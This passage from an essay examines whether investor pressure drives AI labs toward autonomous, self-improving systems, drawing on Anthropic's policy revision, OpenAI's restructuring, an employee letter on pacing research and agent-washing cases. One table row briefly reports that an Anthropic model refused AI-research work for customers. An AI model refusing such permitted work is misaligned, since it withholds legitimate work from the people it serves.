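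Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. Its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
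|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
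| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take full precautions when it is far ahead but takes hardly any when its rival is almost level. The revised policy comes close to adopting that behaviour as a plan.

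Anthropic has since narrowed the gap a little. In April it said it might pause in other situations too, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, released in July, says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The July version also clarified the threshold for automated research, which is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. A model does not cross it if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stays level or slows. Anthropic reasons that other factors may be holding progress back, so the existing trend could continue. This is defensible, but it means AI could be doing much of the research before the threshold applies.

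### Was it the money?

The timing looks suspicious because twelve days before the revised policy took effect, GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, announced that it had co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the revision as part of a trend in which leading developers weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow".

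But Anthropic also adopted the original policy close to a large deal, publishing it on 19 September 2023, six days before Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion. If a company announces three large deals a year, any given date has about a one in five chance of falling within 12 days of one. The timing is therefore weak evidence, especially as funding rounds and policy rewrites both take months to prepare.

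Anthropic's (2026) announcement gives three other reasons. First, the company says it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. By the time a long laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available. Second, the company says the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, it says some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

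Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, is more open about the burden of the old policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. The pledge had been a relatively light burden until then, but it was about to become a very heavy one. By the rough method used earlier for the six-week delay, pushing all profits back two years would reduce a $380 billion company's value by about 17%, or $66 billion, before counting any lost customers.

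Karnofsky mentions investors only in passing. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. On this account, investors' willingness to fund companies that keep going is enough to discourage a pause, even if Anthropic's own shareholders demand nothing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites a broader competitive argument from an executive quoted by TIME, who said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

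Some readers of Karnofsky's essay objected. One pointed out that Amodei and Karnofsky, who is married to another of the founders, both stood to gain enormously from Anthropic's listing. Another said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it. He argued that a commitment you can cancel when it becomes inconvenient is not a commitment. Karnofsky replies that he never relied on a company pausing alone, and points out that the proposal behind such policies already allowed for an escape clause if other developers rushed ahead.

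That reply is consistent with his earlier writing, but it does not help employees who joined because they believed the stronger version. The financial conflict is also real, but its existence is not enough to determine which motive decided the matter, because competition would have pushed the company the same way.

Investor money doesn't easily explain some of Anthropic's other decisions. In the same month as the revision, the company was in a dispute with the American government over restrictions on military use, and it lost a large customer as a result. In November it delayed its next model although no pledge required it to. Karnofsky also says the old policy had led Anthropic to build much stronger filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, even though false alarms annoyed customers. A company can make sacrifices of this size and still refuse one that might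 last for years. If investors influence its safety decisions, their influence is probably greatest when safety measures cost the most.

### OpenAI's shares and its automated researcher

OpenAI provides clearer evidence of investors getting a change they had asked for. It was founded as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The non-profit kept control and a stake of about 26%, and Microsoft held about 27%.

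Investors made some of OpenAI's funding conditional on its conversion to a for-profit company. Those who supplied $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, which planned to invest $30 billion in 2025, could reduce that by $10 billion if the conversion did not happen by the end of the year.

Removing a cap on returns can make long shots more attractive. Suppose an early investor with $1 million at stake compares two plans. One has a 10% chance of returning 100 times the money, and the other has a 1% chance of returning 2,000 times:

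| | Expected return with a cap of 100 times | Expected return without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100 times | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1% chance of 2,000 times | $1 million | $20 million |

A system that automates AI research is a long shot that might pay off this way. However, the example exaggerates the effect on OpenAI, because new investors in 2025 bought into a company already worth about $500 billion and could hardly expect 2,000 times their money. Investors changed who receives the profits, but on paper they gained no say over safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions before they let the conversion go ahead. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission and not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the non-profit can stop a release.

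On the day it completed the conversion, OpenAI also announced that it aimed to build an AI system with the ability of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the company might fail completely at this goal, but that the public should know about it.

In July 2023, before the new shares and when investors' returns were still capped, OpenAI said that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated researcher within four years, to work on alignment. So investors did not give it the idea, but they may have affected the project's scale and purpose. By the time of the two announcements, OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending on computing, which it could not pay for without much more investment. An automated researcher that improves every future product would be much easier to sell to investors than one that works only on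 alignment.

OpenAI announced the targets without a test that outsiders could use to check whether it had met them. The best public sign of progress before the September date came from inside the industry. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter stating that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

### What employees say

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In it, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories disagree among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination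 to pace automated research*.

The letter calls for government involvement on the grounds that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects statements in which several employees went further. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote of incentives to go as fast as possible "even if there are risks". Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, said that no developer was willing to stop alone.

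This is good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to hurry, but weaker evidence that the pressure comes from investors, because neither the letter nor these statements mention them. Developers compete for customers, staff, prestige and computing power as well as capital, and an engineer may not know which of these led to a deadline.

The signatures also need careful interpretation. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of publication, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory. These percentages are approximate because the company sizes come from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share could reflect the views of the people it hires or the example of its chief executive, who signed. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, of which 267,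 almost a quarter, are anonymous. Some anonymous signatories may have feared for their careers, while others may just value their privacy. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, but a request for tools that may never be used costs shareholders very little.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. If the comparison holds, an enforceable agreement to slow down would leave all AI developers and their investors better off. Karnofsky had rejected the comparison in February. He thought that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Such a company might not want a joint slowdown, because it would rather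 catch up.

Events since then have helped the case for an agreement. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that OpenAI had paused its training and that the world might have to pace AI development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence. An agreement may depend mainly on the few companies that didn't sign.

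### Autonomy in name only

Investors' money can also lead developers to claim they have built agents when they haven't. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. Nate promised to let users buy from any online shop at the touch of a button. Saniger raised more than $40 million and told investors that the app used AI to make purchases without human help, except in unusual cases where it got stuck.

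According to the indictment, the true automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines filled in the order forms by hand. Prosecutors say Saniger told staff to keep the automation rate secret, and that investors lost almost everything when the company ran out of money in 2023. The charges alone do not prove that he committed fraud.

If the allegations are true, investors who wanted autonomy paid for a service in which a person handled every purchase. That was bad for them, and for customers who did not know that strangers were reading their orders, but it put no unsupervised agent on the internet. Investors may have valued autonomy mainly because it promised better profit margins. A company that pays a worker for every order has to hire more people as it grows, while software can handle another million orders at little extra cost.

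Milder exaggeration is probably much more common than fraud. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents actually did. It accused the rest of "agent washing", which means relabelling chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents.

Gartner did not publish a detailed method with this estimate, and it sells advice to companies choosing between suppliers. The figure is also dated, because models have improved so much that some products that weren't really agents in 2025 may be now. Still, an estimate this low is a reason not to count every company that advertises agents as evidence that investors have made AI more autonomous. Most companies that added ".com" to their names for similar reasons harmed only their shareholders.

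An exaggerated claim can still lead to a real change later. A company that has told investors its agent works alone needs to show them progress before the next funding round. One way is to remove the human check before the agent is good enough to work without it. According to prosecutors, Nate's engineers did eventually build software to automate some purchases.

### Other reasons to build the same thing

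Developers might build autonomous and self-improving systems even if investors had no preference. The rival explanations make different predictions, and for most of them there is already some evidence:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Investors want it | Developers that depend on outside money go further than those that don't | Google can fund AI from advertising profits and sells an always-on agent too |
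| Customers want it | Autonomy spreads where buyers pay for it | Cognition's valuation rose in step with its sales |
| Researchers find it interesting | People work on it where there is little money in it | Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-rewriting "Gödel machine" in 2003 |
| China might get there first | American developers would slow down if China verifiably did | No such agreement exists to test this |
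| It is useful for building AI | Developers use it themselves even when they don't sell it | Claude does much of Anthropic's research, while one of its models refused such work for customers |

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, an always-on agent, for himself and gave it away. This is evidence against investors being the main cause, because it shows that programmers will build such agents without a funding round, at least when someone else has already paid to train the model.

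Competition with China is the hardest explanation to judge because developers sincerely fear it and also find it convenient to cite. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but also cites the threat from authoritarian states when he opposes a pause. A developer that cared only about its share price could make the same argument. The argument would be more convincing if the developer also supported rules that would cost it money without slowing China.

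These explanations also overlap. Investors value autonomy partly because they expect customers to buy it, so some apparent investor pressure reflects expected demand. Even where researchers chose the goal themselves, they needed investors to pursue it at this scale, because renting the computers for a serious attempt at a self-improving machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How to tell the explanations apart

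The best opportunity for a test would be a change in the supply of money that has nothing to do with AI, such as a rise in interest rates. It should affect a start-up much more than Google. Researchers could score the agents that each developer releases in each quarter by how much they do without approval, and then estimate

*A* = company average + quarter average + *b* × (*D* × *K*) + error

where *A* is the autonomy score, *D* is the share of a developer's spending that comes from outside investors, and *K* measures how easy it is to raise money, using a source unrelated to AI such as the buyout funds in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's study. The quarter average removes anything that affects all developers equally, such as better models or news from China. If *b* is positive, developers that depend on investors release more autonomous agents when money is easy to raise, and hold back when it isn't.

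The same method could be applied to the number of safety tests before a release, or the time between finishing a model and selling it. It would need data on dozens of developers over several years, and most of them would be small firms that rent their models from larger ones. The few companies that train the most capable models may never provide enough cases for statistical analysis.

Private documents would be better evidence about those companies. SoftBank's deal allowed it to withhold money if OpenAI did not change its structure, which is good evidence that investors wanted the change. A contract that tied an investment to a launch date, or to removing an approval step, would be equally good evidence that investors had changed an agent. So would board papers showing that a company dropped a safeguard because it was worried about its next funding round. If the papers showed that the board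 had discussed only customers and competitors, the case that investors were responsible would be much weaker.
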